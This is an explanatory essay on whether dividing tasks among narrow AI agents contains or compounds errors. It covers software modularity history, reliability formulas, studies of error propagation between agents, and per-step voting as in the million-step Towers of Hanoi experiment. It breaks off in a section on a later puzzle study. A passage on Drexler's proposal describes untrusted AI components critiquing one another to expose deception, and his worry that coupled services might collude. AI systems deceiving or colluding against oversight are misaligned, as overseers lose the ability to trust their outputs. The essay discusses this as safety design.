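# Does splitting work across narrow AI agents contain errors or compound them?

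## Narrow agents and the claim that they contain errors

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It chooses an action, uses a tool such as a web search or a program that runs code, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it finishes the task. A multi-agent system puts two or more agents to work on one task or in one environment. Builders often make these agents narrow, giving each one a single small role and only the information and permissions that role needs. Engineers disagree about how this division affects errors. Some expect containment, meaning that an error stays in the part where it arose or is caught before it affects the final result. Others expect propagation, meaning that an error in one agent's output causes errors in the work of others, and think the division may also add errors of its own.

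Suppose a city council wants a short report on whether to replace its diesel buses with electric ones, and four agents produce it. The researcher can search the web and writes a page of notes with prices and fuel costs. The analyst gets the notes and a spreadsheet program, but no web access, and returns a table of costs over twelve years. The writer turns the table into prose. The editor corrects the draft and sends it to the council, which no other agent has permission to do. This is a pipeline, a fixed sequence of agents in which each works on the output of the one before. A handoff occurs whenever one agent passes work or information to another.

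The council could instead put an orchestrator in charge, an agent that divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. An orchestrator can send the researcher back for a missing price, which this fixed pipeline cannot do. But its mistakes also affect more of the work, because every other agent follows its instructions. Either arrangement can include checkers, which are agents, programs or people that test an output before it is passed on. The errors a checker can catch depend on what it can see. The editor, for example, checks the prose but never sees the web pages that the prices came from, so it cannot check the prices against them.

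Now suppose the researcher notes the price of an electric bus without its battery, which the manufacturer sells separately. The analyst's arithmetic is correct, the writer reports the table accurately, and the editor finds nothing to correct. The council reads that electric buses are cheaper. Much of the argument about narrow agents is about how often an early error passes through every later agent like this, and what would have stopped it.

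By 2025 companies were running such systems in production, using orchestrators with worker agents, according to Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, though developers had by then found that multiple agents were poorly suited to focused coding. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a simpler use, parallel search, in which the company has separate agents look for security flaws in separate codebases or files. In research trials Anthropic has also run more closely coupled groups: 45 agents that shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and teams of up to 80 that spent twelve hours building a computer game. Even so, it describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined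 request and reply, but they have trouble working as long-lived peers with no clear hierarchy. The bus report uses agents as tools, which should be easier.

### Why faults might stay local

Supporters of narrow agents argue that they contain errors for several reasons. An agent cannot leak a document it never received, or spend money it has no permission to spend. A small role is easy to specify, so a developer can test it alone. Each handoff is a natural place for a checker, and the developer can use the record of inputs and outputs to trace where a bad figure entered. The developer can also replace a faulty agent without changing the others. Most of these arguments come from software engineering, where they are half a century old, and the original versions had conditions that are easy to leave out when applying the arguments to AI agents.

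Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, quoted a 1970 textbook's claim that in a modular program "system errors and deficiencies can be traced to specific system modules". Such accounts usually left out how to choose the modules, which was the subject of his paper. He compared two designs for a program that indexes a text by rotating the words of each line through every starting position and listing all the results alphabetically. The first design had a module for each processing step (read, rotate, sort and print). In the second, each module hid a design decision from the rest, such as how the computer stores the lines. Changing the storage method meant rewriting every module in the first design but only one in the second.

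Parnas's method confines the effects of a programmer changing the design. He did not claim that a wrong value, produced while the program runs, would stay where it arose. He also called it "almost always incorrect" to begin the division from a flowchart of the processing steps, and a pipeline of agents is such a flowchart. In the bus report, the researcher, the analyst and the writer each make part of the decision about what counts as the price of a bus. A designer who followed Parnas would give one agent that whole decision, from the search to the final figure.

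Work on agents has kept the emphasis on confining changes. *Designing LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025), a review of the field, counts modularity as a design aim in 53 studies, half of its sample, and defines it as the ability to confine changes to a single component. It counts fault tolerance separately, in 24 studies.

The promise about running programs came later, from the computer maker Tandem. Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, wrote that "a failure of a module does not propagate beyond the module". This requires each module to be fail-fast, meaning that it either works properly or detects its fault, signals it and stops. Modules share no state, so one cannot corrupt another's memory, and they communicate only through messages. With a spare for each module, the system keeps running while someone repairs the broken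 one. Field reports from more than 2,000 Tandem systems over seven months supported the claim for hardware. Gray estimated that there were about 50,000 hardware faults, of which fewer than one in a thousand caused a double failure or interrupted service. Most outages came from administration, including mistakes by operators and in maintenance, and from software.

The fail-fast condition is the hard one for language models to meet. A broken disk controller often stops answering, but a model that has misread a web page can produce a fluent paragraph in the right format. *Principles of Computer System Design* (Saltzer and Kaashoek, 2009) lists four things that a component with an internal error may do. It may mask the error so that nothing outside is affected, report it, stop, or carry on and output values, any or all of which may be wrong. Gray's argument needs modules that report the error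 or stop, but the bus price without its battery is an example of carrying on.

Microservices brought modularity to large web applications. Lewis and Fowler (2014), in *Microservices*, describe the style as building one application from a suite of small services, each running in its own process and exchanging simple messages with the others. A monolith, by contrast, is a single program that developers have to rebuild and redeploy as a whole after any change. Users of a service have to go through an explicit interface, and its owners can replace it without replacing the others, so there is good reason to expect a fault in one service to stay there. But any call to another service can fail, so the caller needs a way to handle failure, and Lewis and Fowler count this extra complexity as a disadvantage compared with a monolith. Netflix deliberately caused failures during the working day to test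 whether the rest of its application would keep running.

Drexler (2019) applied the argument to advanced AI in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He proposed that very capable AI need not be one general agent pursuing goals in the wider world. Many services, each with a bounded task, could together do whatever such an agent could, and one of those services would be developing new ones.

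Drexler argued that a system cannot use information it lacks or pass it on, however obscurely it encodes its messages. Developers can therefore limit what a component does without understanding how it works inside. They can also test it separately, without having to ask whether a larger agent with its own aims has an incentive to deceive them during the test. His boldest claim is that adding components nobody trusts can make the whole system safer. If several systems propose answers and several others criticise them, any one critic can expose a deception. For this to work, the systems should differ in their histories, knowledge and roles, and most of what each one does should be hidden from the others.

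These reasons are strong against the dangers that most concerned Drexler, powerful systems that overreach or collude, but weaker against ordinary mistakes. No restriction on the researcher's permissions would have supplied the missing battery. Drexler acknowledged that some tasks, such as translation, require knowledge of indefinite scope, which limits how little a component can be told. He pictured the services as substantially distinct systems, but today's narrow agents can be the same model under different instructions, in which case the critics may miss the same things as the proposers. He also worried that coupled services might come to behave like a single agent.

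### Why faults might compound

The opposing argument is that when every component has to work, each one added lowers the chance that the whole system does. Saltzer and Kaashoek point out that with enough components this chance becomes uselessly small, however reliable each may be. The connections between agents count as components too, because a message can go missing, arrive in the wrong form, or mean different things to the sender and the receiver. Four agents in a row have three connections. If all four exchange messages with one another, they have six, and eighty agents connected this way have 3,160.

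A mistake also gains credibility as it passes from one agent to the next. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical agents, calls this a cascade, in which the next agent accepts the faulty output as correct and builds on it, and the damage grows with every handoff. The analyst accepts the bus price because checking prices is not its role and it has no web access. The containment argument relies on this restriction to keep the analyst from doing harm outside its role, but the restriction also keeps it from seeing the footnote that said the battery was extra.

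Software engineers met a version of this problem with microservices. Lewis and Fowler warned that if components do not fit together cleanly, complexity moves out of the components and into the connections, where it is "less explicit and harder to control". Someone who examines only a small, simple component will see an improvement. *Arbiter* (2026), a study of the standing instructions that developers write for agents, applies the point to faults. Each service can work internally while the agreements between services are inconsistent. This can easily happen with agents. If the researcher's instructions define the price as the list price, and the analyst's instructions assume it is the cost of a bus ready to drive away, the table will be wrong even though both agents followed their instructions and neither is faulty.

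*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) argues for extremely small roles, one step per agent, because a model's output becomes less reliable as material from earlier steps accumulates in its context. The paper acknowledges that a task split into a thousand separate calls has a thousand places to fail, and that one bad step can ruin the result. It responds that a single long run also loses accuracy with length, and that small steps take little compute to repeat and compare. Repeating and comparing steps allowed the paper's system to complete more than a million of them without a mistake.

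That exchange narrows the disagreement a good deal. Both sides can accept that splitting the work adds places to fail, but they still disagree about whether the checks it makes possible remove more errors than the splitting adds. The answer probably varies with the task, since a checker needs some way to tell a wrong step from a right one. It can test a move in a puzzle against the rules, but a bus price that leaves out the battery is harder to catch because it can still look like a valid price.

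### Three questions in one

Asking whether narrow agents "contain errors" may mean asking any of three questions, and a design can do well on one and badly on another.

Error amplification is a common measure of whether splitting work makes the final result wrong more often. It is the ratio of a multi-agent system's errors to a single agent's errors on the same task. The ratio is of little use unless readers know which errors were counted, because a count may give a misspelt street name the same weight as a missing battery.

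Whether the damage from a mistake stays small depends more on an agent's permissions than on its accuracy. Suppose the four agents produce a bad report twice as often as a single agent would, but can only save it to a folder for a council officer to read. The single agent has access to the purchasing system, and one day it loses far more money than the four agents do by ordering forty buses based on a wrong price.

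Noticing and stopping unacceptable behaviour is the job of the overseer, which may be a person or a system. An overseer relies heavily on the trace, the full record of an agent's messages, reasoning and actions during a task. Written handoffs help because someone can compare the researcher's notes with the original web pages. But even if each of the four traces looks fine, the agents' aggregate behaviour, meaning what the whole system does, may still be bad. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite of tests for multi-agent systems, reports that failures often cannot be attributed to a single component or decision.

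Improving a design on one of these counts can make it worse in other ways. Gray distinguished reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing, from availability, which is doing the right thing in time. If any agent in a pipeline can halt the job when a figure looks doubtful, the council will get fewer wrong reports but also fewer reports overall. Saltzer and Kaashoek advise designers to make a component report every error it corrects, because silent corrections can hide accumulating faults. If the editor had web access and quietly fixed the researcher's prices, the council would get better reports, but nobody would learn that the researcher was making mistakes until the editor missed one.

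## How errors add up along a chain of agents

Suppose five agents work in a row, each gets its own part right 95% of the time, and one mistake anywhere spoils the result. Multiplying the five probabilities gives a 0.95⁵, or about 77%, chance of success, so nearly one job in four fails. With twenty agents, the chance of success falls to 36%. Much of the worry that errors compound is based on this calculation.

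The rule depends on the number of steps, however many agents take them, so it is not by itself an argument against splitting work. A single agent that takes the same five steps, and gets each right 95% of the time, also finishes correctly 77% of the time. A fair comparison has to consider what the split changes. A narrow agent may be more reliable at its step than a general agent would be, but information may be lost between one agent and the next.

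Small changes in the reliability of each step have a large effect on how long a job an agent can finish without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this length. If p is the chance of getting one step right and s is the required chance of finishing the whole job without a mistake, solving pᴴ = s gives a maximum length H of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. At 95% per step, an agent has a better than even chance of completing up to 13 steps without a mistake. At 99% the limit is 68 steps, and at 99.9% it is 692. The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors at different steps are independent, and that nobody repairs a mistake. Each assumption fails in some real systems, and some of these failures favour splitting work across agents while others count against it.

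### When splitting pays

Suppose a single agent gets each step right with probability p, a narrow agent does so with probability q, and a handoff preserves what the recipient needs with probability h. If each narrow agent hands its work on once, with the last handing it to the user, each step of the divided job succeeds with probability qh. Over n steps, the single agent succeeds with probability pⁿ and the chain with probability (qh)ⁿ, so splitting the work raises the chance of success only if qh is greater than p.

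Suppose a single agent gets each step right 95% of the time (p = 0.95) and a narrow agent does so 98% of the time (q = 0.98), so narrowing the role cuts errors per step by more than half. If each handoff preserves what matters 96% of the time (h = 0.96), qh is 0.941, and the chain completes five steps correctly 74% of the time, against 77% for the single agent. If handoffs succeed 98% of the time, qh is 0.960 and the chain's figure rises to 82%. The two approaches break even when h = p/q, which is just under 97% here.

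Because q cannot exceed 1, h must be greater than p, so handoffs have to become more reliable as single agents improve. Even flawless narrow agents do worse than a single agent that gets 99% of its steps right if more than one handoff in a hundred drops something important. Handing over less often loosens the condition. If each agent takes k steps before passing the work on, splitting needs only h > (p/q)ᵏ, which for four steps is 88%. But an agent that does four steps has a wider role, so q will probably fall back towards p.

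Agents that work side by side need a different formula. Suppose the council asks five agents the same question separately, and somebody combines their answers without checking, so that one wrong answer spoils the result. If each agent has an error rate of e and their errors are independent, the chance that n agents produce a spoiled result is 1 − (1 − e)ⁿ. With e = 5% and five agents, this is 22.6%, or 4.5 times the error rate of a single agent. The ratio cannot exceed n, even when the errors are not independent, because the chance that at least one agent is wrong is never greater than the sum of their separate error rates. If the measured rate of spoiled results is more than n times the single-agent error rate, either the agents did worse in the team than they would have alone or combining their answers added errors. This formula does not apply if the agents vote, because a single wrong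 answer no longer decides the result. In *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, Banu (2026) proves theorems about error amplification and a penalty for sequential work, and reports that their qualitative predictions are consistent with published benchmarks, which is a weaker test than predicting the actual rates.

A long chain can stay reliable if its agents correct their mistakes. If an agent notices and repairs a fraction r of its mistakes, the effective reliability of a step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. At p = 0.95 and r = 0.8 that is 99%, and a five-step chain then succeeds 95% of the time instead of 77%. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which examined runs of 20 to 200 steps, found that recovery depends heavily on the kind of work. Coding agents didn't notice their mistakes on their own but often recovered because feedback from the environment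 exposed them. Agents that operate a computer's screen and menus noticed their errors but stayed stuck because they lacked such feedback.

The plain product rule is therefore too pessimistic for coding, and splitting the work can do harm by cutting an agent off from feedback. If one agent writes a program and only another has permission to run it, the second agent sees the error message and has to pass it on accurately before the first can use it.

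### Errors that an agent reads back

The product rule uses the same error rate for the fiftieth step as for the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task so simple that models could only make mistakes in carrying it out. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number, added it to a running total and reported the result. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors.

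The accuracy of individual turns also declined, even though the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right. The decline could have come from the length of the conversation or from the model reading its own earlier mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so length does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the researchers inserted more errors.

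Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled the length almost perfectly, but still performed worse when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. Their explanation is that training teaches a language model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a page of wrong sums is quite likely to be followed by another wrong sum. They also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent tests and estimated that between 20% and 48% looked similar, though they warn that judging individual steps in such tasks is subjective.

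This is a good reason to expect q to be higher than p. A narrow agent that starts with a fresh context has no record of earlier blunders to imitate. In the experiments, one model kept going for longer when it could see only its most recent turns, and shorter windows worked better. The method suits this task because the latest total contains everything the next step needs. In a bus report, however, the editor at the end may need a footnote that the researcher saw on the first page. A fresh context also makes the next mistake less likely without undoing one that is already in the total.

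Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, have weakened this argument for splitting. In the same experiment, Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text, and the models no longer see their working from earlier turns, so they start each turn almost fresh. Reasoning also let models complete more steps in a single turn. In 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, while large models that answered directly could not get past six. For simple repetitive work, a single agent can now avoid much of the problem that a fresh context was meant to solve.

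Models find it harder to ignore a flawed attempt at the problem they are solving. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to verify these, and then asked for a new solution. The wrong drafts cut most open-weight models' scores on competition mathematics by around 10–20%. One of these models, GPT-OSS-20B, fell from 52% to 18% on one set of problems. Frontier models' scores fell much less. With one wrong draft, GPT-5 dropped from 88% to 82% on one set and did not drop on another. Telling a model that the draft was wrong did not eliminate the effect. In an arithmetic puzzle that allowed solutions to be compared by structure, the new answers were closer to the wrong draft than answers written from scratch were.

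The wrong drafts in that experiment came from a few of the stronger open models, so, like agents in a pipeline, many of the models were reading another model's mistakes. Giving the next agent a fresh context therefore helps only if the handoff leaves out the bad attempt. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a paper on small models that repeat a failed tool call, points to earlier work in which retries went wrong more often when the failed attempt was still in the context. But it adds that clearing the context also removes the diagnosis of what went wrong. An agent with no record of the failed attempt may repeat it.

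### Errors that change as they travel

A wrong running total is still a number that anyone with the dictionary can check, but an error in a written report changes form as it passes between agents. *The Hallucination Snowball* (Singh and Pawar, 2026) studied this in a pipeline much like the one behind the bus report. A researcher extracts figures from company filings, an analyst computes changes and ratios, a writer turns them into prose, and a reviewer checks the text for consistency. Each agent sees only the text from the agent before it, so the reviewer has no access to the filings.

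Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures in the researcher agent's output, two or three for each of 140 questions, and tracked them through the chain. They shifted sums of money by 15–40% and percentages by 3–12 points. In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold becomes $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst derives an 8.3% rise from it, the writer attributes the rise to supply chain trouble, and the reviewer approves the analysis as well structured. After each stage, Singh and Pawar asked GPT-4o, acting as an auditor without access to the sources, to flag suspicious claims. It caught 72% of the altered figures in the researcher's notes, 60% after the analyst, 53% after the writer and 51% after the reviewer. Most of the drop came when the analyst turned raw figures into derived ones. The reviewer changed little, and detection fell by only two points at that stage.

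A stronger auditor catches more errors, but even the best model tested caught only 87% of those in the researcher's notes. Altered percentages were easier to spot than altered sums of money, because a cost that is 13% too high still looks plausible for a company of Boeing's size.

In a further experiment, Singh and Pawar placed a simple program, which they call a gate, at each of the three handoffs. Each gate compared the figures in the text with reference values and attached a correction when they differed. They report that 24.6% of the planted errors escaped the first gate, 48.3% the second and 89.3% the third. They interpret this as the text becoming steadily harder to check, until almost nothing can be recovered from it. The auditor's results support this general trend, but the 89.3% exaggerates it. The percentages appear to be shares of all 346 planted errors, including those that an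 earlier gate had already removed. Only about a quarter of the wrong figures were still in the text when it reached the last gate, so that gate had far fewer to find.

The same data can be used to test the product rule. Multiplying the three escape rates gives a prediction that 10.6% of the errors will reach the final report, but 16.2% did. Singh and Pawar attribute the difference to figures that had changed format, such as "71.2B" for "$71.2 billion". All three gates run the same comparison, so an error that gets past one because of its format may well get past the others. Together the gates caught 76.9% of the errors, barely more than the 75.4% that the first gate caught alone. They would have caught 89% if their misses had been independent.

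With no checks, 60.7% of the wrong figures survived to the end, compared with 58.4% with a single check after the last agent. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the final check had little chance of reducing errors when no later agent could correct the ones it detected. A more reliable finding is that one check right after the researcher was nearly as effective as three checks. However, in about a third of the cases that the checks caught, the later agents dropped the wrong figure without putting in the right one.

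Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues found in *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) that errors shrank along the chain. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten general subjects such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into single claims, used reference facts and a language model's judgement to score how poorly the evidence supported each claim from 0 to 1, and averaged these into a hallucination score for the answer. In chains of three, the score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, a ratio of 0.64. The paper calls this ratio an amplification factor, but it compares the last agent with the first, not a multi-agent system with a single agent.

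The improvement is smaller than it looks. Factual accuracy fell slightly over the same three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that agents corrected 35%, weakened 19% and deleted 11%. Deleting a doubtful claim lowers the score without making the answer more informative. Another 4% were sound claims that the next agent spoiled or removed.

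The order of the models also accounts for part of the fall. Each model's average score matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first in the main experiment and LLaMA-3-70B always went third. GPT-5.3 had the highest hallucination score of the three models and LLaMA the lowest, so some of the decline may reflect the change of model. In a separate test of other orders, GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it went first and between 0.33 and 0.34 when it went last. By that comparison, passing the answer along reduces the score by about a fifth instead of a third.

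Errors became harder to catch with every handoff in Singh and Pawar's experiment, while later agents cleaned them up in Jamshidi and colleagues' experiment. Differences in design explain most of this. In Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, every agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers, and each had the same job of writing a good answer. The questions covered subjects that any large model has learned well, so an agent that read a false claim about chloroplasts could reject it. In Singh and Pawar's pipeline, each agent saw only the previous text and had to transform it. No model can be relied on to recall a particular company's costs for a particular year, so an agent had no way to spot a wrong figure that fell within the normal range. The experiments also measured errors differently. Singh and Pawar tracked specific planted errors, whereas Jamshidi and colleagues averaged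 over all the claims in an answer, so deleting a claim could count as progress.

Together, the experiments suggest that a later agent reduces errors when it can establish the truth independently, either from what it already knows or from the sources. Narrow roles often remove that ability, as they did for the analyst in the bus report.

### Predicting how far an error will spread

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) try to predict whether a system will contain or compound errors by measuring one agent at a time. In their method, REPA, they run a system twice on the same question, once normally and once with a planted error, and have a language model score how much the two runs differ at each agent's input and output. From many such pairs they estimate how the differences in earlier messages combine in an agent's input, and how strongly the agent's output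 responds. They then multiply these responses along the paths that messages take through the system.

In the simplest case, with one kind of error and agents in a row, the product rule applies again, now with measured values. If three agents pass on 0.9, 0.5 and 1.2 times the error they receive, 0.54 of the original error reaches the end. The second agent reduces the error most, and the third increases it. REPA itself tracks four kinds of error at once and accounts for one kind turning into another along the chain.

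Yu and colleagues tested the method on three Qwen models and six arrangements of agents. They measured how well it ranked conditions by how strongly the final output responded to a planted error. The average rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and 0 for no relation, was 0.84. A regression directly from the planted error to the final output, ignoring the agents in between, reached 0.47. Measuring the agents separately therefore provides information about how the whole system responds to errors.

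REPA was much less impressive at predicting the size of the response. Its average error was 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. It also predicts how much the output will change, not how likely the final answer is to be wrong. A designer could use it to decide which agent to improve first, but not to guarantee a failure rate.

Yu and colleagues also compared errors planted in material that all the agents shared with errors planted in just one agent's input. Errors in the shared material lowered average accuracy over the six arrangements by 16–27 percentage points, depending on the model, while errors in one agent's input lowered accuracy by about 2–4 points. An error that reaches one agent often meets others that have a clean copy, but no agent has a clean copy when the error is in the shared material. A mistake in the council's original request would be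 in the shared material, so dividing the work among agents would not contain it.

In a pipeline an error can only move forward, but in a team whose agents keep reading one another's messages it can circulate, and an agent may come to trust a claim because several others now repeat it. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models this the way epidemiologists model an infection. It defines a false consensus as the point when the share of agents relying on a false claim has stayed above a set threshold for several rounds.

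In the model, β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading it in another agent's message, and δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it by the next round. While only a few agents hold the claim, each round multiplies their number by about 1 − δ + βρ(A). A is a table of who reads whom, and ρ(A), its spectral radius, measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. ρ(A) is 4 for five agents who all read each other's messages, and 2 for a hub that exchanges messages with four others. A single seeded error grows when the multiplier is greater than 1, which means when βρ(A) > δ.

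In a team where every agent reads every other agent, ρ(A) is one less than the number of agents, so each new member makes it easier for errors to spread unless the agents also get better at dropping false claims. For five such agents, Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, so βρ(A) is 1.48, far above δ. These values come from a calibration test in which the agents passed on a meaningless codeword, so they measure copying more than belief.

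In a one-way chain, ρ(A) is zero because no output returns to an earlier agent, so the condition for growth can never hold. A chain can still deliver a wrong report, because the condition covers only whether an error keeps multiplying within a team, and an error can reach the end without multiplying. The fitted β for a chain was 0.92, so an error at the start usually passed to the next agent and from there towards the end.

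Xie and colleagues then planted a plausible but outdated claim about the project in teams of three or four agents, built with six widely used frameworks. In five of the frameworks, every agent came to rely on the claim, and in the sixth, 89% did. Some teams had a reviewer, but the claim still spread. This result is far worse than any in Jamshidi and colleagues' chains, but general knowledge would not have exposed the claim because it was about the project itself.

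In the two frameworks that route everything through a central agent, how far the error spread depended heavily on where it started. It reached the whole team in both frameworks when it started in the central agent. When it started in a worker, it reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other, because the central agent usually didn't adopt it and the other workers could receive it only through that agent. An orchestrator can therefore contain its workers' mistakes quite well.

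## Checking each step by voting and verification

The central agents in that experiment kept errors from spreading because every message had to pass through them. A designer can also plan a check for every step, and much of the case for very narrow agents is that small steps are easy to check. Meyerson and colleagues took this idea to its extreme. They gave each agent a single step and put every answer to a vote, and their system completed more than a million steps without a mistake.

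### One move per agent

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and 20 disks take 1,048,575. Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, reports in its summary *Shattering the Illusion* (2025) that reasoning models that tried to solve the whole puzzle at once failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

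In Meyerson and colleagues' system, each agent makes only one move. Its instructions contain the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The strategy is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it where it is. The agent replies with its move and the resulting position, and a program copies both into the next agent's instructions.

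The program puts the same question to the model several times and counts identical replies as votes for one answer. It accepts the first answer to lead every other by k votes. Before counting, it discards any reply that is longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or breaks the required format, for instance by leaving a disk out of the position. Meyerson and colleagues chose not to repair badly formatted replies with software, as many developers do, because a model that got the format wrong had often become confused about the puzzle too. Asking again takes little computation when a reply covers only one move.

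They chose a model by measuring error rates and prices on a sample of moves. The best value among the commercial models was gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, and they estimated that it saved thousands of dollars compared with the others. They set k at 3, so the run needed at least three replies for every move, or more than 3.1 million in all.

Every move was correct. Voting on most moves ended after three valid replies, and the number of undecided moves fell exponentially with each further round. One move took 18 votes. The instructions listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some replies treated the start of the list as the top of the peg. These replies gave the same illegal move but different resulting positions, which split the wrong votes between two answers.

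### Why a small lead is enough

We can estimate how reliable such a vote is by modeling it as a race between the right answer, which each reply gives with probability p, and a single wrong answer, which it gives with probability 1 − p. This is the worst case, because differing wrong replies would split their votes.

Suppose the right answer wins by w + k votes to w. Any particular sequence of votes that ends this way has probability pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Swapping right and wrong throughout gives a mirror-image race that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏpʷ. The ratio between the two is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, whatever the value of w. Every race has such a mirror image, so the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, and the chance that it wins is

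1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a task with s steps, the chance that every vote is right is this expression raised to the power s.

If a model gets 99% of moves right, the odds that the right move wins by a lead of k votes are 99ᵏ to 1. With k = 3, that means one wrong decision in about 970,000. The puzzle has slightly more moves than that, so the system would make 1.08 mistakes on average and have about a 34% chance of making none. With k = 4, the odds rise to 96 million to 1 and the chance of a perfect run to about 99%. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run is effectively zero. Meyerson and colleagues could use k = 3 because gpt-4.1-mini got only about one move in a thousand wrong on replies of normal length. At that rate, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of a perfect run.

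The required lead, k, grows slowly with the length of the task. At p = 0.99, raising k by one makes a wrong decision 99 times rarer, so a puzzle 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger to keep about the same chance of success. With k = 8, even a model that got one move in ten wrong would have about a 98% chance of solving the 20-disk puzzle.

Each reply increases the right answer's lead by one vote with probability p and reduces it by one with probability 1 − p, an average gain of 2p − 1 votes. Reaching a lead of k therefore takes about k/(2p − 1) replies, which is only 4.1 when p = 0.99 and k = 4.

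### Why the steps have to be small

Voting takes many more attempts when each agent has to make many moves before the answers are compared. A model that gets 99% of moves right will get a thousand in a row right about once in 23,000 attempts. The other attempts go wrong in different places, so almost no two answers match and none builds up a lead in the vote.

Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula shows how quickly this happens when the same model must have a 95% chance of solving the whole puzzle. Giving each agent ten moves costs about 9% more than giving it one, because a few more replies are wasted. Giving each agent a hundred moves doubles the cost, and a thousand moves multiplies it by about 17,000. At this level of accuracy, there is therefore little reason to go down to one move per agent, but a strong reason to stay well below a thousand.

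Voting only on finished solutions would fail because the chance that a single attempt at the whole puzzle contains no mistake is less than 1 in 10^4500. Even a perfect judge would have no correct solution to choose. Splitting the task lets the system discard a single bad move and keep the good ones around it, which is the clearest advantage of dividing work among narrow agents.

### What the puzzle makes easy

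The puzzle meets several conditions that most work does not. Somebody already knows how to divide it into steps, and every agent receives a strategy that works. Cognizant describes the system as executing a known plan, and names planning and generating ideas as the next problems to work on. Handoffs are also perfect, because the next agent needs only the position and the previous move, and a program copies the position exactly.

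Voting also requires definite answers that a program can compare. Two agents that write the same paragraph of the bus report in different words would appear to disagree. The right answer also has to be the most likely one, because voting favors whichever answer is most common. Suppose 60% of the replies to a question about bus prices overlook the separate battery, and the rest give the full price. A single reply is right 40% of the time, but a vote is right only 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% with k = 10.

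The formula also assumes that errors in replies to the same question are independent. Meyerson and colleagues compared two runs over 10,000 randomly chosen moves and found no move that both got wrong. This is weak evidence, because at one error in a thousand each run would contain only about ten errors, too few to reveal a modest correlation. In the full run, which was more informative, both votes were wrong on many more moves than independence predicted when they kept long replies and repaired bad formatting. Discarding those replies removed some of these excess double errors, which mattered more than the small improvement in average accuracy.

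In tasks where one decision feeds into another, all the voters can also inherit the same mistake. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of agents that work out value-added tax, warns that a wrong classification can bias the later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. If a product is misclassified and five agents then vote on its tax rate, all five may choose the rate that applies to the wrong product.

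Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the Towers of Hanoi, but say they were not trying to produce a solution. They argue that the puzzle is a good way to measure how many dependent steps language models can carry out without tools. This defence is fair, but the result is limited evidence about practical work. People mostly need a language model for steps that they cannot write a program to do, and those steps are less likely to have one exact answer and a tiny error rate.

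In a smaller experiment on multiplication, agents worked out for themselves how to divide the work. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and further agents solved the pieces and voted on the solutions. With enough votes, gpt-4.1-mini multiplied pairs of five-digit numbers perfectly and reached 95% accuracy on six-digit numbers. This approach doesn't need a plan known in advance, although it was tested here on a task that a calculator can do.

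### Voting on less regular tasks

The method fails on a slightly less regular puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tested it on Checkers Jumping, in which n red and n blue pieces on a one-dimensional board must swap places. The puzzle takes only 168 moves when n is 12, far fewer than the Towers of Hanoi. Like Meyerson and colleagues, they gave each agent one move and the winning strategy, and they accepted the first answer to lead by three votes. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side, but only 16% with 12.

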